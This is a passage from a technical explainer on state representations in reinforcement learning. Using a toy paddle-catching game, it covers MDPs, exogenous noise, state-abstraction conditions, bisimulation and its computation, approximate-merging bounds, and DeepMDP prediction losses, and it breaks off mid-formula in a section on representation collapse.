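# What a reinforcement learning agent should encode: state representations, bisimulation metrics and information theory

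## What is a state representation, and why does an agent need one?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn reward. The agent may be a program that plays a video game or controls a robot. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new observation. A state representation is the internal code that the agent computes from its observations and uses to choose its actions.

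Most of a camera image has no bearing on which action is best. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated car in city traffic, which needs to know the speeds of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights but not the colour of the buildings. Researchers who work on state representations study what the agent should encode and how to train a neural network to encode it.

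The video game *catcher* is a much smaller example, and it is enough for most purposes. A piece of fruit falls from the top of the screen, and the agent slides a paddle left or right to catch it. The agent gets a positive reward for catching the fruit and a negative one for missing it, and the episode ends after one fruit. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) used this game to compare ways of training representations. In one version, the background was filled with ten new coloured circles at every step.

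Suppose the screen has four columns. The fruit falls straight down and lands within four moves. On each move, the paddle shifts one column or stays where it is. Catching the fruit earns +1 and missing it earns −1. The background shows one of 1,024 scenes.

### The decision problem

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action, so knowing earlier states would not change the probabilities (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). In the small game, a state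 consists of the paddle's column, the fruit's column, the number of moves left and the background scene, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 1,024 = 65,536 states.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

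$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum equals the total reward the agent should expect if the run had a $1-\gamma$ chance of stopping at every step.

Two functions record how good things are under a given policy. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. For an optimal policy, the action values $Q^*$ satisfy

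$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

and the agent acts optimally by picking an action with the highest $Q^*$. Take $\gamma = 0.9$, two moves left, and a paddle two columns to the right of the fruit. Moving left earns nothing now and allows a catch on the next move, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Staying put makes a miss certain, so its value is −0.9. The background scene enters neither number.

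### The encoder and what reads it

A computer could store a table of action values for 65,536 states, but this is impractical for real images. The frames in the experiments by Rakelly and colleagues have 64 × 64 pixels, and new circles appear at every step, so the agent will practically never see the same frame twice. It has to apply what it learned from one frame to others that differ in thousands of pixels.

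In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network called an encoder, $\phi$, turns the observation $o$ into a representation $z = \phi(o)$, usually a list of numbers far shorter than the list of pixels. The policy $\pi(a\mid z)$ depends only on $z$. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) examines actor-critic methods in which one encoder feeds both an actor network, which picks the action, and a critic network, which estimates action values. If the encoder drops the fruit's column, neither network can recover it from $z$.

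One can train the whole agent from reward alone, so that the encoder learns whatever helps the policy. Echchahed and Castro report that this approach needs more data and generalises worse as environments grow more complex. This is the main practical reason to give the encoder its own training objective, and so to ask what that objective should be.

### When one observation is not enough

So far the frame has shown everything relevant, but often it doesn't. In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may not reveal it. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot chooses its action from the latest observation alone, it will do the same thing in all of those corridors.

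The paddle game becomes partially observable if a steady wind pushes the fruit sideways. A single frame shows where the fruit is but not which way it is drifting. Two successive frames show the direction, so a common remedy is to feed the encoder the last few frames together ("frame stacking"). But if the fruit passes behind a cloud for five frames, a stack of two is not enough, and the agent has to remember where it last saw the fruit.

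The general solution is to encode the history. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) defines the first history as the first observation, and each later one as the previous history plus the last action and the new observation, $h_t = (h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The encoder then computes $z_t = \phi(h_t)$. The history includes actions because they carry information too. If the cloud hides the paddle, the agent can still work out the paddle's column by counting its own moves. Since the history grows with every step, the encoder must compress it, typically with a recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory. One principled summary of a history is the belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states.

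### What matters in the paddle game

We can sort the variables on the screen by whether the agent's actions change them and whether the reward depends on them. The light in the last row was added to the game to cover the remaining case.

| Variable | Do actions change it? | Does the reward depend on it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paddle's column | yes | yes |
| Fruit's column and height | no | yes |
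| Background scene | no | no |
| A light that blinks when the paddle moves | yes | no |

In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) sorted information in this way and argued that optimal actions depend only on what is both controllable and relevant to reward. In their example, a person who wants sunlight in the room should open the curtain whatever the weather. Stated this broadly, the claim fails for the fruit, which the agent must take into account even though it cannot control it. In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) raise essentially the same objection, using the example of a driver who must respond to surrounding vehicles and the weather.

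The two positions differ less than they appear to. The formal condition in Wang and colleagues is narrower than the slogan. It allows the agent to ignore an uncontrolled variable that affects the reward if the variable evolves independently and only adds a separate term to the reward. A bonus point whenever the background turns green would meet this condition, because it raises the value of every action by the same amount and so doesn't change their ranking. The fruit doesn't meet it, because the reward depends on whether the fruit and paddle are in the same column.

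The two-way split is still used. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) takes a pretrained network that predicts video frames and recodes its internal description of each frame into four groups, one for each combination in the table. Only the two "controllable" groups receive the action, and a reward predictor uses only the two "reward-relevant" groups. When only the background of a scene changed, most of the resulting change in the code stayed out of the reward-relevant groups. On six tasks with an altered background, object or maze, planning with the recoded model scored 0.307, compared with 0.246 for the original, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. The separation therefore seems to help somewhat, though both models remain far from expert performance.

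### Aliasing and exogenous noise

An encoder *aliases* two states when it gives them the same representation. Aliasing is useful when two frames have the same paddle and fruit but different circles. Both frames call for the same action, and the agent only has to learn it once if they share a code. But aliasing can also prevent the agent from acting correctly. If the paddle is in column 2, the agent should move left for a fruit in column 1 and right for a fruit in column 4, and no policy can do both if the two frames share a code.

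In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) describe two ways an encoder can fail. It over-abstracts when it merges states that differ in some essential way, and under-abstracts when it creates many copies of what is essentially one state. In their example, an agent walks past a pond and its camera also records the ducks. An under-abstracting encoder gives a separate code to every combination of the agent's position and the ducks' arrangement.

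The ducks are exogenous noise, meaning they change on their own, the agent's actions do not affect them, and the reward does not depend on them. Unlike the grain in a photograph, they are partly predictable, because a duck's current position is a good guide to its position a moment later. So although an encoder trained to retain whatever helps predict the future can safely discard grain, its training encourages it to keep the ducks.

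The model that Efroni and colleagues introduced for this situation is the exogenous block MDP. Behind each observation stand a relevant state $s$ (from here on without the background) and a noise variable $\xi$, and the two evolve separately:

$$P(s',\xi' \mid s,\xi,a) = p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(\xi'\mid \xi).$$

The action appears only in the first factor. The pair $(s,\xi)$ generates the observation, $o \sim q(\cdot \mid s,\xi)$, and the "block" assumption is that no two different pairs can generate the same observation. In an ordinary block MDP, different states likewise never generate the same observation, but there is no separate noise process. As *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it allows only noise that is independent from one time step to the next. The paddle game also needs the reward to depend on the observation only through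 $s$, a condition stated in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

The fruit has to be part of $s$, because putting it in $\xi$ would make the reward depend on $\xi$, which the last condition forbids. Efroni and colleagues describe $s$ as the information the agent can manipulate, but the equation allows $s$ to include the fruit even if the agent can't manipulate it, since nothing in $p(s'\mid s,a)$ requires the action to influence every component of $s$.

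Under these assumptions, a perfect encoder exists, which maps each observation to its $s$. Luo and colleagues call it the oracle encoder, and say a learned encoder achieves perfect denoising if it gives two observations the same code exactly when the oracle does. In the small game, the oracle has 64 codes, while a full description has 65,536. Focusing on the relevant state can also help with learning. When that state evolves almost deterministically, Efroni and colleagues prove that their algorithm can explore the environment with an amount of data that grows polynomially with the number of relevant states and does not directly depend on the number of noise states.

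The block assumption is strong. A cloud that hides the fruit violates it, because fruit in column 1 and fruit in column 2 then produce the same picture, and the agent must again encode histories. Hiding the noise is less serious. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) studies a variant in which the agent can choose whether a "noisy TV" is visible, so an observation may not determine the noise. The agent generally doesn't need to decode the noise anyway. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) aims to learn only $s$, and notes that $\xi$ may be very large.

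### Counting in bits

Information theory gives a way to say how much a representation keeps. The entropy of a variable $X$ is its average uncertainty,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

measured in bits. If all four columns are equally likely, the fruit's column $F$ has an entropy of 2 bits. With all states equally likely, the 64 relevant states account for 6 bits and the background for another 10.

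Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$, where $H(X\mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose a representation $Z$ records only which half of the screen the fruit is in, left or right. Two columns remain possible, so $H(F\mid Z) = 1$ bit and $I(F;Z) = 2 - 1 = 1$ bit.

Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y\mid W) = H(X\mid W) - H(X\mid Y,W)$, is what $Y$ adds about $X$ for someone who already has $W$. Let the paddle's column $P$ be uniform and independent of $F$, and let $C$ record whether the paddle is directly under the fruit. The chance of this is 1/4, so

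$$H(C) = \tfrac14\log_2 4 + \tfrac34\log_2\tfrac43 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

The fruit's column alone gives no information about $C$, because the chance is 1/4 wherever the fruit is, so $I(F;C) = 0$. Once the paddle's column is known, the fruit's column determines $C$, and $I(F;C\mid P) \approx 0.81$ bits. The identity that Liu and colleagues use to estimate such quantities gives the same answer: $I(F;C\mid P) = I(C;F,P) - I(C;P) \approx 0.81 - 0$. Anyone who scored each variable by its own mutual information with $C$ would discard the fruit and, by symmetry, the paddle.

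### Four demands that pull apart

A good representation should keep the information an agent needs to make decisions and drop the rest. It should also be easy to learn from and remain useful when the task changes. Echchahed and Castro describe a tension between keeping and dropping information, because too much slows learning but too little prevents the agent from reaching the optimal policy. The paddle game shows that the other two requirements make a good representation even harder to find.

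A code with three symbols, for fruit to the left, overhead and to the right, carries about 1.6 of the 16 bits in the full description. It is enough for optimal play, since the agent need only move towards the fruit, but it is a poor code to learn from. "Fruit to the left" covers both a fruit one column away with three moves to go, which the agent can catch, and a fruit three columns away with one move to go, which it can't. The same action under the same symbol therefore leads sometimes to +1 and sometimes to −1, and the average the agent observes depends on how often it has been in each situation. Rakelly and colleagues make the general point that a representation can express the optimal policy and still prevent the agent from learning it, whereas one that preserves the optimal action values guarantees that Q-learning, a standard method for estimating those values from experience, will converge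 to an optimal policy.

Keeping the right information doesn't guarantee easy learning either. If we number the 64 relevant states in a random order and use the number as the code, the code keeps everything relevant and drops the background. But codes 17 and 18 may require opposite moves, so what the agent learns about one doesn't help it with the other. Three separate numbers for the paddle's column, the fruit's column and the moves left carry the same 6 bits, and a very simple network can subtract one column from the other to find which way to move.

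If the task changes so that the reward is for holding the paddle in column 2, the three-symbol code fails because it does not record where the paddle is, but the 6-bit code still works. If the agent must instead catch the fruit when the background is green as it makes its last move, and dodge the fruit otherwise, the 6-bit code fails too, because the right last move depends on the background. The background was noise for the original reward, but the new policy needs it and cannot recover it if the encoder was trained to discard it.

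## Which differences between states can an agent safely ignore?

The 6-bit code and the three-symbol code for the paddle game can both express the best policy, but they merge very different sets of frames. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) puts such codes in order by comparing five possible conditions for merging two states.

### Five conditions for merging

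Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the five conditions. Suppose an abstraction $\phi$ gives states $s_1$ and $s_2$ the same code. Then, from the strictest condition to the loosest, they must have

- the same model: for each action, the same reward and the same probability of reaching each group of merged states;
- the same values under every policy: $Q^\pi(s_1,a) = Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ and policy $\pi$;
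- the same optimal values: $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$;
- the same best action and value: $\arg\max_a Q^*(s_1,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s_2,a)$ and $\max_a Q^*(s_1,a) = \max_a Q^*(s_2,a)$;
- the same best action: $\pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$.

The table shows the fewest codes the paddle game needs under each condition, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a paddle that does not move when pushed against the edge. The last column describes two states that an agent may merge under that condition but not under any stricter one. The numbers in that column are rewards, and the first is always for the same action.

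| Merged states share | Fewest codes | Example of a new merger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 50 | Two frames that differ only in the background |
| Values under every policy | 50 | One state leads to a sure 0.5, the other to an even chance of 1 or 0 |
| Optimal values | 18 | One state leads to a choice of 1 or 0, the other to a choice of 1 or −1 |
| Best action and value | 10 | A choice of 1 or 0, and a choice of 1 or −1 |
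| Best action | 3 | A choice of 1 or 0, and a choice of 3 or 0 |

Even the strictest condition merges some of the 64 relevant states. With one move left, a fruit two or three columns away is out of reach, so every action earns −1 in both cases. Most of the drop from 50 to 18 comes from early in the game. With four moves left, the agent can still catch any fruit whatever it does first, so all 16 positions have the same optimal values, although their models differ.

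Each condition implies the next one down. The step from the model to the values under every policy follows by induction on the number of moves left. With none left, all values are zero. If merged states have equal values with $n$ moves left, they also have equal values with $n+1$ left, because the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average of the $n$-move values over the groups it may reach, and merged states have the same reward and the same chances of reaching each group. Their values therefore stay equal as $n$ grows without limit.

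The proof holds only for policies that act alike in merged states, not for every policy. For example, a policy might move left when the background is green and right when it is red. If the background keeps its colour for the whole episode, this policy earns different returns from two frames that differ only in colour, even though they have the same model.

The remaining implications still hold under this restriction. Policy improvement can start from any policy that acts alike in merged states and switch, in every state, to the action with the highest value under that policy. Since merged states have equal values, the improved policy can also treat them alike. Repeating the improvement ends at an optimal policy, so merged states have equal optimal values. The last two implications are immediate, because states with equal optimal values have the same best action and the same value for it,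 and the final condition requires only the same best action. Ni and colleagues extend part of this ordering to encoders of histories, where preserving the model again implies preserving the optimal values, but not the reverse.

### What happens when the agent learns from merged states

Q-learning keeps one estimate for each code and action. After every step it moves the estimate $Q(\phi(s_t),a_t)$ some way towards

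$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\phi(s_{t+1}),a').$$

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman restate the 2006 theorem on when an agent can safely merge states. If merged states share their model, their values under every policy or their optimal values, Q-learning converges and yields an optimal policy. If they share only the best action and its value, the estimates may never settle unless the agent keeps its behaviour fixed while it learns, but the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. If they share only the best action, Q-learning can converge to a policy that is not optimal. In planning, the best policy for the merged problem is also optimal in the original under every condition except the last, where it may not be.

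The update rule explains which differences are safe to ignore. When merged states share the best action and its value, that action has the same correct target in all of them. Other actions may have different targets, so their estimates are averages that shift with the agent's behavior. But none of those targets exceeds the best action's value, so their average can't exceed it either. When merged states have different values, the agent misjudges every action that leads to them, and the error spreads to earlier states.

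A three-state problem is enough to show this. The agent starts at an entrance, makes two moves and stops, and there is no discounting.

| State | *left* | *right* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entrance | pays 0, leads to the rich room | pays 1, leads to the poor room |
| Rich room | pays 2 | pays 3 |
| Poor room | pays 0 | pays 1 |

The best plan is left and then right, for a total of 3. Since *right* is the best action in both rooms, the loosest condition allows the agent to merge them, and the merged code can still represent the best plan. But the agent won't learn that plan. If a fraction $p$ of its *right* moves in the merged room happen in the rich room, its estimate for *right* there tends to $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. If $v$ is the highest estimate in the merged room, the agent values *left* at the entrance at $0 + v$ and *right* at $1 + v$, so it prefers *right* whatever $v$ is. It walks into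 the poor room and collects a total of 2, and further experience does not correct the error.

The example is modelled on one in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005), which credits the underlying point to McCallum's 1995 work. It also explains an entry in Abel's thesis that could mislead. Abel lists a value loss of zero for states that share a best action, but that is the loss of the best policy the code can express. Here that policy earns 3, but the agent doesn't learn it.

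Jong and Stone still merged states by best action, but they let the agent ignore a variable only inside an option, a temporary mode of behaviour that the agent can choose like any other action. If ignoring the variable leads to bad results in some state, the agent learns not to choose the option there. They tested this on a simulated taxi with 500 states, in which the passenger's destination makes no difference to the best action until the passenger is on board. A statistical test on the values from 25 runs of Q-learning recovered this pattern. Jong and Stone also warn against checking variables one at a time. If the screen showed the fruit's column twice, the agent could ignore either copy but not both.

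The looser conditions are attractive because they let an agent merge more states. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid task whose state consists of the agent's position, a colour and a counter. Preserving the optimal values requires the position and the colour, because the colour determines the reward for one useless action. Preserving just the best action and its value requires only the position. But an algorithm that merges states by their optimal values or best actions has to solve the problem first, which Walsh and colleagues consider worthwhile when the agent can reuse the result on related tasks. The model condition merges the fewest states, but an algorithm can check it directly from the rewards and transition probabilities.

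### Bisimulation and how to compute it

An equivalence between states that preserves the model is a bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the definition, which goes back to Dean, Givan and Greig. An equivalence relation $\sim$ is a bisimulation if, whenever $s \sim s'$, every action $a$ satisfies

$$R(s,a) = R(s',a)$$

and

$$P(C\mid s,a) = P(C\mid s',a)$$

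for each class $C$ of equivalent states. Here $P(C\mid s,a)$ is the total chance of landing anywhere in $C$, found by adding up the chances of reaching its members.

Two bisimilar states may lead to different individual states, as long as they lead to each class with the same probability. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where one bisimulation groups observations by the position and dirtiness of each dish, regardless of the wallpaper.

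*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) treats bisimulation as equivalent to the model condition of Li and colleagues, which is correct under this definition. A more recent paper, *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds*, claims that the model condition implies bisimulation but not the reverse. That can only hold if it defines bisimulation more loosely than the two equations above.

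Bisimulation can also be described in terms of learning. Consider tables of action values that treat merged states alike, and an update that sets every entry to the reward plus the discounted best value at the next state. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that one update keeps merged states alike in every such table exactly when the merging is a bisimulation. It follows from the definition that a bisimulation guarantees this. For the converse, if the table starts with all zeros, the updated entries are just the rewards, so merged states must have equal rewards. If the table starts with 1 for the states in one class of merged states and 0 elsewhere, the updated entries differ between merged states unless those states have the same chance of reaching that class.

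More than one relation can satisfy the definition of a bisimulation. For example, a relation in which every state is equivalent only to itself qualifies. The useful bisimulation is the coarsest, which has the fewest classes. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) computes it with an algorithm adapted from the minimisation of automata. The algorithm begins with large groups and splits a group whenever its members differ in their chance of reaching some other group. The following problem with six states illustrates the algorithm.

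| State | Reward for either action | *forward* leads to | *quit* leads to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 3 or 4, each with probability 1/2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

1. Group the states by reward. This gives {5} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 6}.
2. Compare the chances of reaching {5}. *Forward* reaches it with probability 1 from states 3 and 4, and with probability 0 from states 1, 2 and 6. The large group splits, leaving {5}, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 6}.
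3. Compare the chances of reaching {3, 4}. *Forward* reaches it with probability 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 from state 1, with probability 1 from state 2, and with probability 0 from state 6. This leaves {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}.

No further split is possible, because the members of each group now have the same chances of moving to each group under both actions. The agent can solve a problem with four states instead of six, and it can treat states 1 and 2 alike even though their next states differ.

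The algorithm never separates two bisimilar states, so its result is the coarsest bisimulation. Each initial group is a union of bisimulation classes because bisimilar states have equal rewards. Bisimilar states also have equal chances of reaching each class, and therefore any union of classes, so no later step splits them. Dean and Givan designed their version to work on a description of the problem in terms of variables, so that it wouldn't have to list every state.

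### Matching actions as well as states

The paddle game has a symmetry that bisimulation does not capture. Suppose one move remains. In one frame the paddle is in column 1 and the fruit in column 2, and in another the paddle is in column 4 and the fruit in column 3. The frames are mirror images, but *right* earns +1 in the first and −1 in the second. Bisimulation compares the frames under the same action, so it treats them as different.

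An MDP homomorphism can relabel the actions too. It maps each state $s$ to a state $f(s)$ of a smaller problem and, separately for each $s$, maps each action $a$ to an action $g_s(a)$ of that problem. The rewards and transitions must agree after the relabelling:

$$R'(f(s),g_s(a)) = R(s,a), \qquad P'(x\mid f(s),g_s(a)) = \sum_{u:\,f(u)=x} P(u\mid s,a),$$

where $R'$ and $P'$ belong to the smaller problem and $x$ is any of its states. Bisimulation is the special case in which $g_s$ leaves every action as it was.

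For the two frames above, let $f$ map both to the first frame, and let $g_s$ keep the actions unchanged in the first frame and swap *left* and *right* in the second. The action that earns +1 then has the same label in both. Matching mirror images throughout the game reduces the 50 bisimulation classes to 27, slightly more than half, because a few classes are their own mirror images, such as the one for fruits that are out of reach on the last move.

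To act, the agent finds the best action in the smaller problem and then, in the real state, picks an action that $g_s$ maps to that one. This second step needs information that $f$ discards. A policy that depends only on the shared code would choose *right* in both frames and miss the fruit in one of them. So the agent can learn one rule for both sides of the screen, but it has to keep track of which side it is on.

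### How much approximate merging can cost

All of this assumes that some states match exactly, but often none do. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) generated a random problem with 100 states and three actions, where each action led to one of two random states with equal probability. No two states had identical optimal values, so exact merging couldn't combine any of them.

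They therefore allowed an agent to merge states whose optimal values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. The merged problem takes its rewards and transitions from a weighted average over the states in each group. If the agent solves that problem and uses the resulting policy $\pi$ in the original one, its loss from any state $s$ satisfies

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

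with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The proof has three steps. Abel and colleagues first show that action values in the merged problem are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones. The action that looks best in the merged problem can then be overrated by that amount while the truly best action is underrated by as much, so choosing it once costs at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Finally, the agent may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of the costs adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

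| | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest possible return | 10 | 100 |
| Bound on the loss | $200\varepsilon$ | $20{,}000\varepsilon$ |
| Bound for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | 0.2 | 20 |
| Value of $\varepsilon$ at which the bound becomes empty | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$, the agent's horizon, is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. Making the horizon ten times longer multiplies the bound by 100, but the highest possible return by only 10. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the guarantee limits the loss to at most 2% of the highest return at a discount of 0.9, and at most 20% at 0.99. An agent with a long horizon therefore needs much finer distinctions between states for the same guarantee.

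Merging by similar models gives a much weaker guarantee. If the rewards, and the chances of reaching each group, differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the bound is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\bigl(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\bigr)}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. For 64 states and a discount of 0.9 it comes to about $115{,}000\varepsilon$, which says nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.00009. Small errors in the chance of reaching each group can add up over the groups, which is why the number of states appears. This is awkward, since the model is what an algorithm can check without solving the problem.

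Actual losses can be far smaller than these worst cases. In a version of the taxi task with 626 states and a discount of 0.95, Abel and colleagues found no loss at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, where the bound allows a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. The value fell sharply once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.025. They attribute this drop to the task having a single goal, since the agent earns nothing once merging removes a distinction it needs to reach that goal. The value declined smoothly in the random problem, where many policies are nearly optimal. The algorithm solved each problem before merging its states, so these experiments show how much merging is possible but not how to find it without solving the problem first.

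How the agent carries a policy back to the original problem may also matter. *On the relation of bisimulation* compares a naive and a "smart" way to do this after approximate merging, and reports that the smart one has a better guarantee and performs better on randomly generated problems.

### When a reward changes by a thousandth

If *forward* in state 4 of the six-state problem gives a reward of 0.001 instead of 0, states 3 and 4 have different rewards, so the algorithm separates them at once. It then separates states 1 and 2, because state 1 reaches state 3 with probability 1/2 and state 2 reaches it with probability 1. The four classes become six, so each state has its own code. Yet with a discount of 0.9, state 4 has a value of 0.901 and state 3 has a value of 0.9, while the values of states 1 and 2 differ by only 0.00045. An agent that estimates rewards from experience will practically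 always have errors of this size, so it would almost never find two states bisimilar, even when they are.

A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ would merge these states again, but it doesn't define clean groups. With a tolerance of 0.001, a state with value 0.9000 matches one with value 0.9008, which matches one with value 0.9016, but the first and last don't match. The grouping therefore depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the states, so Abel and colleagues randomised the order in their experiments.

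Abel's thesis also covers a rule that avoids the problem by rounding optimal values up to a multiple of some width $d$ and merging states whose rounded values agree. This gives proper groups, but a tiny difference in value can still separate two states. With $d = 0.1$, 0.9 stays at 0.9 while 0.901 rounds up to 1.0, so states 3 and 4 separate again. But a state whose *forward* action is worth only 0.801 could share a code with state 3.

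Any rule that classifies two states only as "same" or "different" needs a cutoff. A bisimulation metric avoids this by measuring how far apart the states are, so changing one reward by a thousandth moves state 4 only slightly away from state 3.

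## Can an agent learn what matters by predicting its own next representation?

Bisimulation metrics are one way to avoid a cutoff. Another is to turn the definition of bisimulation into prediction errors and train an encoder to make them small. Ni and colleagues restate the definition as two conditions on an encoder $\phi$. For every history $h$ and action $a$, some functions $R_z$ and $P_z$ must satisfy

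$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid h,a] = R_z(\phi(h),a), \qquad P(z'\mid h,a) = P_z(z'\mid \phi(h),a),$$

where $z'=\phi(h')$ is the next representation. The present representation and the action must therefore be enough to predict the expected reward and the distribution of the next representation. Ni and colleagues prove that an encoder meets both conditions exactly when all the histories it merges share the same model. The next observation appears in neither equation, so an encoder for the paddle game can drop the background.

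### Two losses

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, turned the two conditions into losses that a neural network can minimise. One network, $\bar R$, predicts the reward from the representation and the action, and another, $\bar P$, predicts the next representation:

$$L_R(s,a) = \bigl|R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)\bigr|, \qquad L_P(s,a) = W\bigl(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a),\, \bar P(\cdot\mid \phi(s),a)\bigr).$$

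Here $\phi P$ is the distribution of the next state's representation, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Gelada and colleagues assumed in their experiments that everything was deterministic, so $W$ was the distance between the predicted and the actual next representation.

Minimizing the losses together separates states as Dean and Givan's splitting algorithm does. Suppose an encoder for the six-state problem has one code for state 5 and another for the rest. The reward loss is zero. But *forward* leads to state 5 from state 3 and not from state 1, so no predictor can be right about both if they share a code. The encoder can remove this error only by separating states 3 and 4 from the others, and removing the same kind of error then requires separating state 6 from states 1 and 2. Unlike the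 algorithm, which separates states over any difference in reward, the losses penalize small differences only slightly. If state 4 gives a reward of 0.001 and shares a code with state 3, the best reward prediction is off by only 0.0005.

Small losses guarantee accurate values. Suppose the losses are at most $L_R^\infty$ and $L_P^\infty$ in every state, and take a policy $\pi$ that depends only on the representation. Let $\bar Q^\pi$ be its action values in the learned model, and suppose that these values change by at most $K$ per unit of distance between representations. Then

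$$\bigl|Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar Q^\pi(\phi(s),a)\bigr| \le \frac{L_R^\infty + \gamma K L_P^\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

At each step, the model's error can be up to $L_R^\infty$ in the reward and $\gamma K L_P^\infty$ in the discounted value of the next state. Summing these errors over time, with discounting, gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $K=1$ and both losses at 0.01, the learned values are within 0.19 of the true ones. Two states with the same code can therefore differ in value by at most twice the bound. With zero loss, the encoder never gives the same code to states with different values under $\pi$.

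This bound depends on a constant $K$, which may be large, rather than on the number of states, which weakened the earlier bound for merging by similar models. For the optimal policy of the learned model, Gelada and colleagues show that $K = K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$ suffices, where $K_R$ and $K_P$ limit how fast the predicted reward and next representation change with the present one. This requires $K_P<1/\gamma$. At a discount of 0.9, one step may then multiply the distance between two representations by at most about 1.11, which they acknowledge is a relatively strong assumption. An agent can also measure its losses only in the states it visits. If the losses are averages over those visits, the bound on the difference between two states grows as the policy visits either of them less often.

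Gelada and colleagues tested the losses on DonutWorld, where an agent runs around a ring-shaped track and sees the track as a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels. The encoder had to compress each image into two numbers, and recovered the agent's position. An autoencoder, which learns to reproduce an image from a short code, arranged its codes less meaningfully even when it reproduced the images almost perfectly. In a version with four identical tracks, the DeepMDP encoder gave almost the same code to matching positions on all four, as a bisimulation would.

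### Collapse

An encoder that outputs zero for every observation predicts its next representation perfectly. Researchers call this failure "collapse". In DonutWorld, Gelada and colleagues found that the encoder tended to collapse early in training. It then recovered, because a constant representation cannot predict rewards that vary, and a small self-prediction error allowed a large drop in the reward loss. A loss on the agent's value estimates helps for the same reason.

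Both remedies depend on the agent seeing different rewards. In the paddle game, every reward before the last move is zero, so a constant encoder also has no reward loss on those moves. Ni and colleagues describe an earlier agent, CRAR, whose representations collapsed when rewards were scarce. Its designers added a penalty that pushes the codes of randomly chosen states apart. Contrastive objectives build a similar effect into the main loss.

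The most common remedy changes how the encoder learns from its errors. If the gradient of the loss flows through both sides, the encoder can reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. A "stop-gradient" prevents this by treating the target as a fixed number:

$$\bigl\| g(\phi(h),a) - \bar\phi(h') \bigr\|^2,$$

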